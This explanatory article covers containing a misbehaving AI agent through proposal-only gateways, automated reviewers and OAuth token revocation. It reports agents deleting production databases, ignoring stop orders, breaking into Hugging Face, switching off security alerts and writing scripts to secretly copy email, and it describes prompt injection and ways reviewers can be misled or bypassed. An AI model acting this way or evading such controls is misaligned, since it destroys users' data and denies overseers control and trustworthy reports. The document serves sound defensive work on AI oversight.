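# Stopping harm from an AI agent without shutting it down: proposal-only modes, token revocation, index freezes and channel blocks

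## How an agent causes harm and where it can be interrupted

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads input, chooses a next step, calls outside software (a tool), reads the result and repeats these steps until the task ends. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, connects it to files, accounts and tools and determines which actions the agent can take, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains.

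Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code, move money and run devices. An agent that starts to do harm is often still doing useful work. Its operators can shut it down entirely, or they can remove one ability and leave the rest running. The four main ways to remove an ability are to make the agent propose actions without carrying them out, revoke its credentials, freeze the document store it draws on, or block the channels through which it receives and sends content. Each of these is a lever, meaning an intervention that removes one of the agent's abilities during an incident.

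In February, *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) found that safety mechanisms for agents focused almost entirely on preventing failures and offered little for containing them or recovering afterwards. By September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that several companies were developing ways to stop agents in an emergency.

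### One refund, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an online household goods shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customer email, retrieves the shop's policy documents, issues refunds through a payment service and sends replies. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for her $60 back.

1. The email arrives, and the harness copies it into the model's context, the text from which the model works. Anyone who knows the address can put words there. A channel block cuts the path here, by closing the inbox or refusing a sender.
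2. Software searches the retrieval index, a searchable store of documents or memories, and adds the closest matches to the context. In this case it finds the passage that allows refunds within 30 days. An index freeze acts at this point: it keeps new entries out, and operators can combine it with quarantine of suspect ones.
3. The model writes a tool call, a line of text that names a tool and its settings: refund, order 4417, $60. Nothing outside has changed yet. None of the four levers acts on the model itself.
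4. The call reaches the gateway, which is software outside the model through which every tool call passes and which can allow, change, hold or refuse it. Proposal-only mode takes effect here. The gateway holds the refund until someone else approves it.
5. A token authorises the call. A token is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service, usually within a set scope and until a set time. The payment service checks the token and knows nothing of the reasoning behind the request. After token revocation it refuses.
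6. The outside system changes. Sixty dollars leave the shop's account, and the agent emails the customer to confirm. A channel block on outgoing mail can still stop the email, but no lever brings back the money.

The harness then feeds the result back to the model and the loop continues. Some agents also write notes into their own index, so notes from one case become context for the next.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, maps much the same path and classes the model as an untrusted code generator. On this view, operators must assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The components they can hope to rely on are on either side of step 3: the software that executes tools, the credential store and the process that fills the index. The levers also act on these components.

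The steps can be far apart in time. A poisoned document can sit in an index until the right query retrieves it, which Dehghantanha compares to a latent bug. When an operator notices a wrong refund at step 6, the cause may be content that entered at step 2 a week earlier.

### Containment and blast radius

Computer security already treats this kind of work as a distinct step, called containment. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. It follows detection and is followed by eradication, which removes what let the incident happen or persist, and then recovery, which restores normal service. If a false policy document has led the shop's agent to overpay, holding further refunds is containment, which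 leaves the document in place. Deleting the document is eradication, and letting the agent resume all its duties is recovery.

Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents puts containment before investigation. Responders disable a feature, apply a filter or throttle access while they work out how far the problem extends, aiming to reduce active harm within the first hour. Some harm happens much faster. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software, in nine seconds, and the company's systems stayed down for more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. Containment helps when harm repeats or spreads, but no control that a person had to trigger would have stopped this deletion in time.

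An incident's blast radius is everything it has affected or could still affect, including systems, data, people and other agents. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured the blast radius of an incident in a small smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with one corrupted entry, and the assistant then operated a desk lamp when users asked. A separate automation agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving. In a typical run without containment, 15 of 81 tasks had taken in the corrupted data by then, and seven bad lamp commands had gone through. Another 13 bad commands followed, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert.

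The experimenters then compared four controls. Rejecting the faulty schedule at its source let all 13 later commands through, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Shutting down the faulty agent's team protected the lamp but left users without the assistant. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy automation agent. Revoking only the assistant's permission to command devices stopped all the bad commands without affecting the automation agent.

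That last control is an example of the narrowest effective lever, the intervention that stops the harm while removing the least useful function. Which lever qualifies depends on what the operators count as harm. The experimenters had classed text replies as needing no protection, so the assistant kept answering questions, and about 33 answers per run still drew on the corrupted schedule. The same question arises in the shop over residual access, which is what the agent can still do after a lever has taken effect. Without its payment token, the refund agent cannot move money, but it can still promise refunds in writing.

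The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, likewise advises containment at the "smallest possible unit" and explains why organisations fail to achieve it. Conventional containment isolates fixed components such as a server, an application or an account. An agent changes which services it uses while it runs, so responders struggle to tell which component to cut off, and those who cannot tell tend to stop everything. Products have begun to offer more precise controls. Axios reported that the "Agent Kill Switch" from the software company MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

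### What a full shutdown costs

Turning off the refund agent stops it from starting any more refunds, including correct ones. Customers with broken lamps get no answer, staff take over a queue they may no longer have enough people to handle, and any system that relied on the agent loses its input. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, which covers planned retirements, reports a practitioner's advice to study an agent's last 60 days of activity before turning it off, but nobody has time for that in an emergency.

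A worse problem is that a shutdown can interrupt a transaction halfway. Suppose the payment service has sent the $60, and the shutdown arrives before the agent has marked the order as refunded. Whoever takes over sees an unpaid claim and may pay it again. TechTarget suggests rolling back the interrupted transaction and losing some of its data. That works for a database the shop controls, but not for money already in a customer's account.

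A shutdown can also destroy the agent's working state, including the conversation so far, intermediate results and a half-finished plan. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for this software, describes killing the whole group of running processes as the clean way to stop a tool, although the tool's partial work is lost. The loss matters to investigators as well as customers because, as the AI Safety Institute points out, an AI system's faulty behaviour is hard to reproduce afterwards. The context in which the agent went wrong may be the best evidence available, and a shutdown can destroy it unless the harness has logged it.

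None of this rules out a full stop. If harm is severe and every path is suspect, an hour of lost refunds is cheap.

### What a full shutdown leaves running

The off switch may also fail to stop the harm. In-flight work, meaning actions already started, queued or delegated when a lever is applied, can continue after the agent stops. According to Lu (2026) in *Safe AI Evaluation*, the agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled something for later, or launched a program that runs on its own. Saved instructions and shared memory can influence other agents after the run has ended. Stopping an agent can even trigger new work if a program monitors the agent's regular signal and starts a task when the signal stops.

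At the shop, this might be a batch of refunds that the payment service will process overnight. Cancelling what is in the queue prevents only some of the harm. In the seven workflows that Zhan and colleagues tested alongside the smart home, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when a late alert fired. Only one of them already existed as a call that someone could cancel. The rest would come from downstream tasks that had not yet run.

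Stop commands in common agent software may not stop the work, judging by Zhan and colleagues' comparison of official documentation. Under A2A, a protocol agents use to pass each other tasks, cancellation is an attempt "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The CrewAI framework has time limits but no stop command. A stop can also fail because of its timing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* records a case in which a run, killed in the instant between locking a resource and getting ready to receive stop signals, leaves its command running and the lock in place.

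Credentials also keep working after an agent is shut down. Anyone who holds an API key (a long-lived password for software) or a token can use it until responders disable it at the service that issued it. If the refund agent passed its payment token to a helper, or an attacker tricked it into revealing a copy, that copy stays valid after the agent is switched off. IT Brew adds that a setting on one cloud platform that trusts tokens from another can also be left behind. A shutdown affects only what the operators control. Lu notes that once an agent has altered another organisation's system or sent data out, stopping it does not necessarily undo the effect.

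### Why the lever has to sit outside the model

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest way to interrupt it, but it doesn't always work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw on her email when it deleted hundreds of messages, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). She had told it to confirm before acting. PC Gamer reported that she sent several orders to stop from her phone, without effect, and had to run to the computer the agent was running on. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue suspects that the size of the inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long context to make it fit. If so, the instruction to confirm may have been lost.

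Another user replied that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that trigger an abort when a user sends them alone, without relying on the model to interpret them. By default, other messages sent during a run go to the model as further guidance, and it may misread them or give them little weight, as it may with the emails it is processing. "Do not do that", Yue's first attempt, is on the list today, but it is unclear whether it was there in February. According to the same page, users stop programs running in the background by asking the agent to kill them, so stopping those programs still depends on the model.

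An agent can cause harm without ill will by misreading an instruction. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent told not to send workplace chat messages took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*. Stops should be enforced from outside the agent, because even an agent that obeys 99 stop commands in 100 is too unreliable in an emergency. TechTarget claims that an agent that can ignore a kill command will ignore it, but that is too strong, and the argument for outside enforcement doesn't depend on it.

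A control outside the model can also be much simpler than the model. Lu observes that a network rule can block the public internet without understanding the agent's plans, and a payment service can likewise refuse a revoked token. Lu requires that no agent be able to change or bypass such controls, and the AI Safety Institute asks for a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working while the AI system misbehaves. A stop button on a screen does not guarantee any of this. When a user clicks stop on an agent in the chat service Slack, Slack ends any message the agent is streaming and notifies the app, but the app must halt the work itself, according to the instructions in Slack's *agent_session_stopped*. Outside enforcement is also limited, because a gateway can hold only the calls that pass through it.

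### Three causes, and why they call for different levers

Operator error is the most ordinary cause of harm. Someone at the shop uploads a draft policy that allows refunds for 300 days instead of 30, and the agent follows it and refunds nine-month-old orders. Because nobody is working against the operators, a narrow repair is likely to be enough. They can quarantine the draft and have a person approve refunds until they have checked the other documents.

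Manipulated input looks similar from outside, but it involves an opponent who can reword the message and try another route. For example, a customer's email may carry hidden text telling the agent to send the refund to another card. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical factory case in which a planning agent reads an outside report containing a planted command and ships goods in the middle of the night. Operators need to close the channel or clean the index, and look for other agents that have read the same material. If the agent could have disclosed a token, they should revoke that too.

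The third cause is the model's own conduct. The refund agent, told to close complaints quickly, finds that paying everyone closes them fastest. OpenAI attributed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to models whose actions were misaligned with the tasks it had set them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a smaller case that OpenAI disclosed in November, in which an agent wrote scripts after a context reset to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this was a side effect of training against prompt injection. Blocking one sender or cleaning the index does little here, because the problem starts at step 3 and may recur with the next task. It is more useful to intervene later in the path, at the gateway, the token and the outgoing channels. Operators should also expect workarounds, since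 an agent whose first approach fails can plan again and try another tool.

Existing classifications do not always separate these causes. In slides for a NIST workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026) sorts AI incidents into intentional and unintentional, which groups user error with a system's unauthorised decisions. That may be enough for tracing an attacker, but it is too coarse for choosing an intervention, because correcting an instruction fixes the user's error and may leave the system's behaviour unchanged.

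Real incidents also mix these causes. At PocketOS, the agent found a mismatch in its credentials and chose to fix it without asking, which was the model's conduct, but it could reach both the live database and the backups because of how people had set up its access. Sorting out such a case takes time, and Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect. Responders at the shop will usually know that money is leaving before they know why. Revoking the payment token stops further refunds under that token whatever the cause, whereas quarantining a policy document helps only if the document caused them.

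## Proposal-only mode: the agent recommends and someone else acts

An operator who knows that refunds are going wrong, but not why, can keep the refund agent running and remove only its ability to make changes. In proposal-only mode, the agent still reads email, looks up policy and calculates what the shop owes each customer, but someone else must approve or issue each refund. Infosys' *Agent Incident Response Playbook* calls this safe mode and advises companies to build it, alongside a full kill switch, before an agent goes live. For example, if an agent started approving the wrong invoices, people would authorise every invoice until the fault was fixed.

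Proposal-only mode can stop a wrong refund whatever its cause, but only if the reviewer can recognise that the refund is wrong. Most of the mode's weaknesses come from this reliance on the reviewer.

### How the gateway turns a tool call into a proposal

Many agents carry out an action almost as soon as they propose it. Patel, an engineer who built an assistant for on-call staff at Amazon's Prime Video, noticed that its log recorded each tool call as proposed and then, a few hundred milliseconds later, as executed. Nothing in between could refuse the call. Proposal-only mode stops the agent after the proposal and leaves the action to someone else.

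To do this, the gateway needs a list of which tools change something and which only read. People have to write the list beforehand, based on what each tool does and not on its name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works from such a list. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and text searches run immediately, and so do edits inside the user's project, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through a check first. The refund shop would use a stricter list during an incident. Its agent would be allowed to look up an order, but not to issue a refund, send an email or edit an order record.

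When the model writes a call to one of the restricted tools, the gateway saves the call instead of forwarding it. The record holds the tool's name, the exact arguments (order 4417, $60, the original card), the time, and a link to the email and policy passage that the agent had read. The agent receives a message that the action is pending. This message shouldn't read like an error, because the model may then try again or look for another tool that does the same job. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a safeguard against this in the company's coding agent, Codex. After a refusal, the software tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround, and it aborts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

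A reviewer opens the record and approves or rejects it. On approval, the gateway sends the saved call itself, so the model cannot substitute a different one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and services, calls the boundary between proposal and execution a "verification wall" and requires every call that changes something to pass a check there. Calls that bypass the gateway and refunds already in the payment service's queue still go through.

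### What an approval has to cover

Suppose the reviewer approves the $60 refund on order 4417. If the gateway records this as permission to refund that customer, the agent can then refund a second order or send $600. The approval must therefore apply to one saved call with its exact arguments and work only once. Any change to the amount, the card or the order number creates a new proposal that needs a new decision.

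Review can fail to stop harmful actions when a user's permission is loosely worded. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code did more than its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but interpreted something the user said as broader permission than it was. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

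*Designing for Doubt* (2026) compares two ways of detecting consent in a conversation. Software can search for words such as "yes" or "confirm", which is simple but misses clear agreement in other words. Or a separate model can judge what the user meant, provided it sees only the user's message and not the material that may have misled the agent. An approval button attached to the saved proposal removes the need for interpretation. Codex comes close to this when a user overrules a refusal. The user picks the refused action from a list, and the permission covers one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse.

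Approvals also go out of date. After the reviewer approves a refund, a colleague may refund the same customer by phone before the gateway sends it. Immediately before it acts, the gateway should check that nobody has refunded the order, that the amount is no more than the customer paid and that the card is the same. If anything differs, the proposal goes back to the reviewer. An expiry time deals with changes these checks don't cover. The shop might let an approval lapse after 15 minutes and an unread proposal after an hour, because by then the customer may have written again or investigators may have found a fault in the policy document.

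### Read-only tools, dry runs and two kinds of reviewer

The strictest way to run an agent in proposal-only mode is to remove every tool that changes something. The agent can then only describe what it would do, and a staff member issues the refund by hand. The gateway holds no calls, so nobody can release a bad one by mistake. But staff have to copy order numbers and amounts, which is slow and introduces new errors.

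In a dry run, the tool reports what it would change without changing it. *AgentSOC* (2026), a design for automating a company's security work, starts actions as dry runs and fully executes them only when conditions in the live system meet set requirements. A dry run might show that a clean-up command would delete 4,000 files when the user expected 40, which is hard to tell from the command itself. Some tools don't support dry runs, though. A payment service, for example, may offer no way to rehearse a refund. The gateway also has to set the dry-run option, because the agent could leave it out.

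When a person approves each action, the exact tool call stays ready to run. The reviewer can compare it with the customer's email, release it in one step, and use knowledge that no system holds, such as what was said in a phone call that morning. Each review takes the reviewer's time and attention.

A second model can take the person's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. A separate agent judges each request by the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, which a person would otherwise have had to review by hand, went to the reviewing agent, which refused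 seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Designers disagree about how much the second model should see. OpenAI's reviewer reads a shortened transcript that includes tool results but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so they could not sway the reviewer toward a bad decision, and removed tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Its reviewer did worse on tests of overstepping when it could read both. However, the restriction also means that if the agent proposes cancelling a particular job, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent got the job's number from a search or made it up.

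In synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had overstepped its task, and 99.3% of those prompted by planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. But Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a security guarantee, because testers misled it. If an incident stems from the model's own conduct, a reviewer that runs on the same or a closely related model may also have the same fault.

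### How much useful work survives

Two research designs give an idea of what a gate stops and what its drawbacks are. Both are for agents that respond to computer incidents by restarting services or cutting machines off the network, so a wrong action can itself cause an outage. They are less restrictive than full proposal-only mode because they let low-risk calls run and send only the riskier ones to a person.

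In *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, Patel presents the Guarded Incident Response Agent, which passes every proposed tool call through a gate with five checks. Policy rules reject calls to forbidden tools, and a format check rejects arguments outside the permitted form or range. A risk check scores the action: reading from a stale cache scores 0, restarting a host scores 7, and deleting customer data in bulk scores 10. A classifier looks for planted instructions in the logs and tickets that the agent reads. Calls that pass these checks but exceed a set risk level go to a person. The gate can also rewrite a call as a dry run.

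Patel tested the design in 2,250 simulated runs covering five incidents and four types of planted instruction. The share of planted instructions that succeeded fell from 64% without the gate to zero with all the checks in place, and a score for blast radius fell from 0.736 to 0.145. Policy rules and format checks alone still let 4% of the planted instructions through. With all the checks, fixing an incident took 4.7 steps on average instead of 2.4. Patel used a scripted stand-in for the language model to isolate the behaviour of the gate, so the results provide little evidence of how a real model would respond to refusals, for instance whether it would reword its request until something passed.

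Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, tested a similar gate, Agent-Lock, with GPT-4 as the agent. The agent must submit each action in a fixed format, with its target, its evidence and a way to undo it. Fixed rules then allow the action, block it or send it to a person, based on the company's register of machines, its approved changes and its maintenance windows. The rules always block disruptive actions against the most critical systems, such as the servers that handle staff logins. A machine missing from the register is treated as critical.

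The test consisted of 50 synthetic incidents, each run five times. Twenty were clear threats, 15 were unusual but harmless events, ten had instructions planted in the logs, and five used forged logs to incriminate the company's own machines.

| Outcome | No gate | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out against a clear threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or wrong action after a harmless event | 14% | 10% | 0% |
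| Harmful or wrong action after planted instructions or forged logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock thus kept nearly all of the useful work, and its checks added only 54 milliseconds on average. It wrongly rejected 6% of valid actions. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. The threats had clear signatures, the same researcher wrote the rules and the cases, and none of the cases reconstructed a real incident. The experiment also tested only the checks on single actions, not the rules for sequences of actions.

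Agent-Lock also gives little weight to text that an outsider can write, such as the browser name that a visitor's computer sends to a website. When Addington switched this check off, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with the 22% in the table for an agent with no gate at all, so the comparison is better evidence that the check helps than of how much it helps. Agent-Lock updates its register of machines every hour and keeps a local copy for up to another hour, so a decision may rest on information almost two hours old. That delay may be acceptable for a list of servers, but a check on whether someone has already refunded an order has to query the payment service directly.

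### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent on Replit, a software development platform. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which it described as a measure to prevent changes to live systems.

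SaaStr's published account shows that the freeze was only an instruction. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, including in eleven warnings in capital letters, but it still had write access, and SaaStr found a true freeze impossible to enforce on the platform. The agent could reach live data because Replit used a single database for development and for customers, which SaaStr had not realised. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr recovered it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, although it held real data.

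Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days. NDTV reported his announcement that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a chat-only planning mode. The planning mode appeared in Replit's September 5 release notes (Replit, 2025). SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The separate database is the stronger protection, because it keeps the agent away from customer data even when a user forgets to select a mode.

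The current documentation doesn't fully resolve that doubt. Replit's *Plan mode* describes a switch that lets users plan without modifying their code or data. The agent starts building once they approve the plan, which is a list of tasks rather than exact calls. According to another page, users can ask for a plan in plain language, without a separate mode, and should state explicitly if they want no implementation. Unless the software also blocks changes, preventing them depends on the model following the instruction, as it did with Lemkin's freeze.

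### What gets past the gateway

An agent can disclose private data just by requesting a web page. The address can contain a customer's card number, which reaches whoever runs the site before any page comes back. This is why Claude Code's list does not treat web requests as harmless reads. At the shop, an agent checking a parcel's progress on a courier's website may pass on the customer's name and postcode. To prevent such disclosures, the operator has to hold outgoing requests as well, or block the channel.

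A wrong label can also let a whole tool bypass review. Codex decides whether some outside tools need approval partly from annotations, which are labels that accompany the tool, so a tool that changes records but is labeled read-only may run without review. Users create similar gaps when they tire of prompts. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python". That rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores such broad rules, but Anthropic concedes that its list of them will always be incomplete. During an incident, the safer default is to hold every unclassified tool for review.

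Reviewers can also approve a harmful action because the proposal misleads them. If the agent writes "refund for damaged lamp, within policy", a busy reviewer may check the sentence and not the order, and an agent that has read a contaminated policy document will write that sentence with no intent to deceive. The approval screen should show the exact call and facts the gateway has fetched itself, such as the delivery date and earlier refunds. It also needs a running total, because some harm shows only across several proposals. Ten $60 refunds to one card, for example, may each look reasonable. Agent-Lock similarly calls in a person when an agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions in under a minute.

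Trębacz and colleagues add that a model that hides its intentions can write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. In a shop, internal notes can play the same role as the sandbox. If the gateway lets the agent edit them without review, a person could later approve a refund based on a false note.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. The high rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of what it reviews.

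In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

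Anthropic published these figures while making automated review its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a shop employee watching for bad refunds should do better. Even so, the decline over a session is a serious warning for an operator who plans to have one person review a queue all day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

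People examine some proposals more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but a plan gives the reader something to judge. The shop could therefore group the day's refunds under the policy passage that justifies them, so that a reviewer can see when 40 payments depend on one odd rule. The list would still need to show each payment's exact arguments, or the approval would again be too loose.

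### When proposals arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose the agent produces 120 proposals an hour and a careful reviewer needs two minutes for each. One reviewer clears 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 90 every hour. After eight hours, 720 proposals are waiting, which would take the same reviewer another 24 hours to clear even if no more arrived. Four reviewers could just keep up if the proposals came in evenly and nobody took a break.

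Waiting times climb quickly. With one reviewer working in order of arrival, a proposal that arrives at the end of the first hour has 90 ahead of it and waits three hours. If unread proposals expire after an hour, the first ones lapse about 80 minutes into the day. The queue then levels off at 120, but only because three out of four proposals lapse unread, which leaves those customers no better served than if the agent were off.

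To keep pace, a lone reviewer has to make each decision in 30 seconds. Even at two minutes each, the reviewer reaches the fiftieth decision after an hour and 40 minutes. By their fiftieth decision, Anthropic's testers were missing about 19 in 20 dangerous commands.

The shop can shorten the queue by letting a fixed rule approve the safest refunds. If three quarters of the proposals are for less than $20 and match an undisputed delivery record, 30 an hour are left for review, which one person can handle. The rule needs a daily limit for each customer and for the whole shop, since a faulty or manipulated agent can split a large refund into small ones. A second model could screen the queue instead. It would probably send human reviewers more cases than in OpenAI's snapshot, which came from normal work, because an agent in the middle of an incident is likely to make more bad proposals.

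Failing that, the shop can cap the agent at 30 proposals an hour. The shop will pay no more refunds than it would with an overflowing queue, but staff can decide which customers wait and put the oldest claims first.

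## Token revocation: removing the agent's authority to use a service

Revoking the refund agent's payment token stops its calls to the payment service, including those that go around the gateway, because the service itself rejects them. Revocation also needs no reviewer, whereas proposal-only mode works only on calls that reach the gateway, and only as fast as someone can read the proposals.

After revocation, the agent may lose access on its next call or keep it for another hour or more, depending on the kind of token and how the service checks it.

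### Tokens and keys

Many services give software access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. When the shop connects its agent to the payment service, a manager approves permissions such as looking up payments and issuing refunds. This approval is called the grant. The server that manages these permissions, called the issuer, then gives the agent's software an access token and a refresh token.

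The software sends the access token with every call. Access tokens usually expire quickly, after an hour by default at Microsoft. The software sends the refresh token only to the issuer, which returns a new access token. Refresh tokens last much longer, 14 days or more in Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, according to Mohammad (2024) in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*.

Some services instead issue a long-lived API key, which the agent sends with every call. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* gives the example of a background agent that uses such a key to deploy code.

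The agent should never hold the signing key, which is the secret key the issuer uses to sign tokens. Services check the signature with a matching public key, so anyone who steals the signing key can make tokens that look genuine.

If the shop revokes only the access token, the agent's software can use its refresh token to get a new access token moments later. To keep the agent out, the shop has to revoke the refresh token or the grant behind it.

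### The OAuth revocation procedure

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure. The agent's software sends the token and its own credentials to the issuer. The issuer checks the credentials, confirms that it gave the token to that software, and invalidates the token. If the issuer runs on several servers, the change may reach some later than others.

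The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. An issuer that can revoke both should invalidate every access token from the same grant when it revokes a refresh token, but it may leave the refresh token valid when it revokes an access token.

When asked to revoke a token, the issuer reports success both if it has revoked the token and if it doesn't recognise it, since an invalid token needs no further action. An operator in a hurry who pastes in the wrong string may therefore wrongly believe that the agent's token has been revoked.

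Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the procedure for routine events, such as a user logging out or uninstalling an app, and did not intend it as a defence against theft. It is awkward to use in an incident because the request has to come from the software under suspicion, and the operators may not have a copy of the token. Revoking the whole grant from the issuer's administration page usually works better. The standard allows this, since an issuer may invalidate tokens at any time to deal with a threat.

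### Whether the service asks the issuer

Revocation changes the issuer's records, but it stops a refund only if the change reaches the payment service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes one way to arrange this. The payment service sends the token it has received to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active. The reply can also include a valid token's permissions and expiry time, but for a revoked token it states only that the token is inactive.

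If the service checks the token with the issuer on every call, revocation takes effect on the next call. This adds a request to the issuer for every refund. To reduce the load, a service may cache each response and reuse it for a while, but a revoked token then keeps working until the next check. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can turn caching off. A payment service is a good candidate for this.

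The alternative is a self-contained token, which carries its permissions and expiry time under the issuer's signature. The payment service checks the signature with the issuer's public key and reads the rest from the token, without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but the service cannot detect that a token has been revoked.

*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, describes the effect in Entra ID, which many businesses use. After an administrator who suspects an attack disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token that the attacker already holds can still work for up to 90 minutes. Entra ID supports neither the standard revocation procedure nor introspection. Microsoft says it left out introspection because checking with the issuer on every call would use too many resources.

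### How many more calls get through

During the delay, the agent can still use the service. Suppose the refund agent makes four calls a minute, and the shop revokes the agent's refresh token just after it receives a new access token.

| How the payment service checks the token | Longest delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer every time | None | 0 |
| Asks the issuer and caches the answer for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 |
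| Checks only the signature, token lasts five minutes | 5 minutes | 20 |
| Checks only the signature, token lasts 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 240 |

If every call is a wrong $60 refund, the 60-minute token in the last row can cost the shop up to $14,400 after it revokes the agent's access, compared with up to $120 for the 30-second cache. A revocation is as likely to come late in a token's life as early, so the 60-minute token allows 120 more calls on average, half the maximum. These figures assume four calls a minute, but a faulty agent or a thief with a copy of the token may make calls faster.

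Shortening token lifetimes is a simple partial fix, but it makes agents depend more on the token issuer. If tokens last five minutes, each agent has to fetch a new one 12 times an hour, and a ten-minute outage at the issuer cuts off every agent. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks".

### Sending the revocation to the service

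A service that uses self-contained tokens can still act on revocations if the issuer notifies it of them. Microsoft's Entra ID does this through continuous access evaluation, which builds on an open standard for sharing security signals between companies' systems. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra ID sends the event to subscribed services. If one of them then receives a token for that account, it compares the token with the event, refuses the call and sends the software back to Entra ID for a new token. Entra ID checks the account again before issuing one.

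ERNW timed this in four Microsoft services by sending requests every ten seconds until one failed. ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so the results show typical behaviour rather than guaranteed limits.

| Change | Delay that Microsoft documents | Delay that ERNW measured |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator revokes an account's refresh tokens | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10–40 seconds in SharePoint and Teams, often up to 5 minutes in Exchange |
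| Token arrives from a network address outside the permitted range | None | None |
| Administrator changes a group's members | Up to a day | Not tested |

At the shop's four calls a minute, 15 minutes still allows 60 calls. If the shop accepts the agent's token only from the network address of the agent's own server, a thief who tries the token elsewhere fails immediately, but the rule doesn't stop the agent itself from misusing it.

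Removing the agent from the group that may issue refunds restricts it less than disabling its account, but may take hours longer to take effect. Microsoft advises administrators who need a group change to work immediately to revoke the account's sessions as well. Mistakes also take time to undo. If an administrator disables a user account and immediately re-enables it, Exchange typically needs another 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the account.

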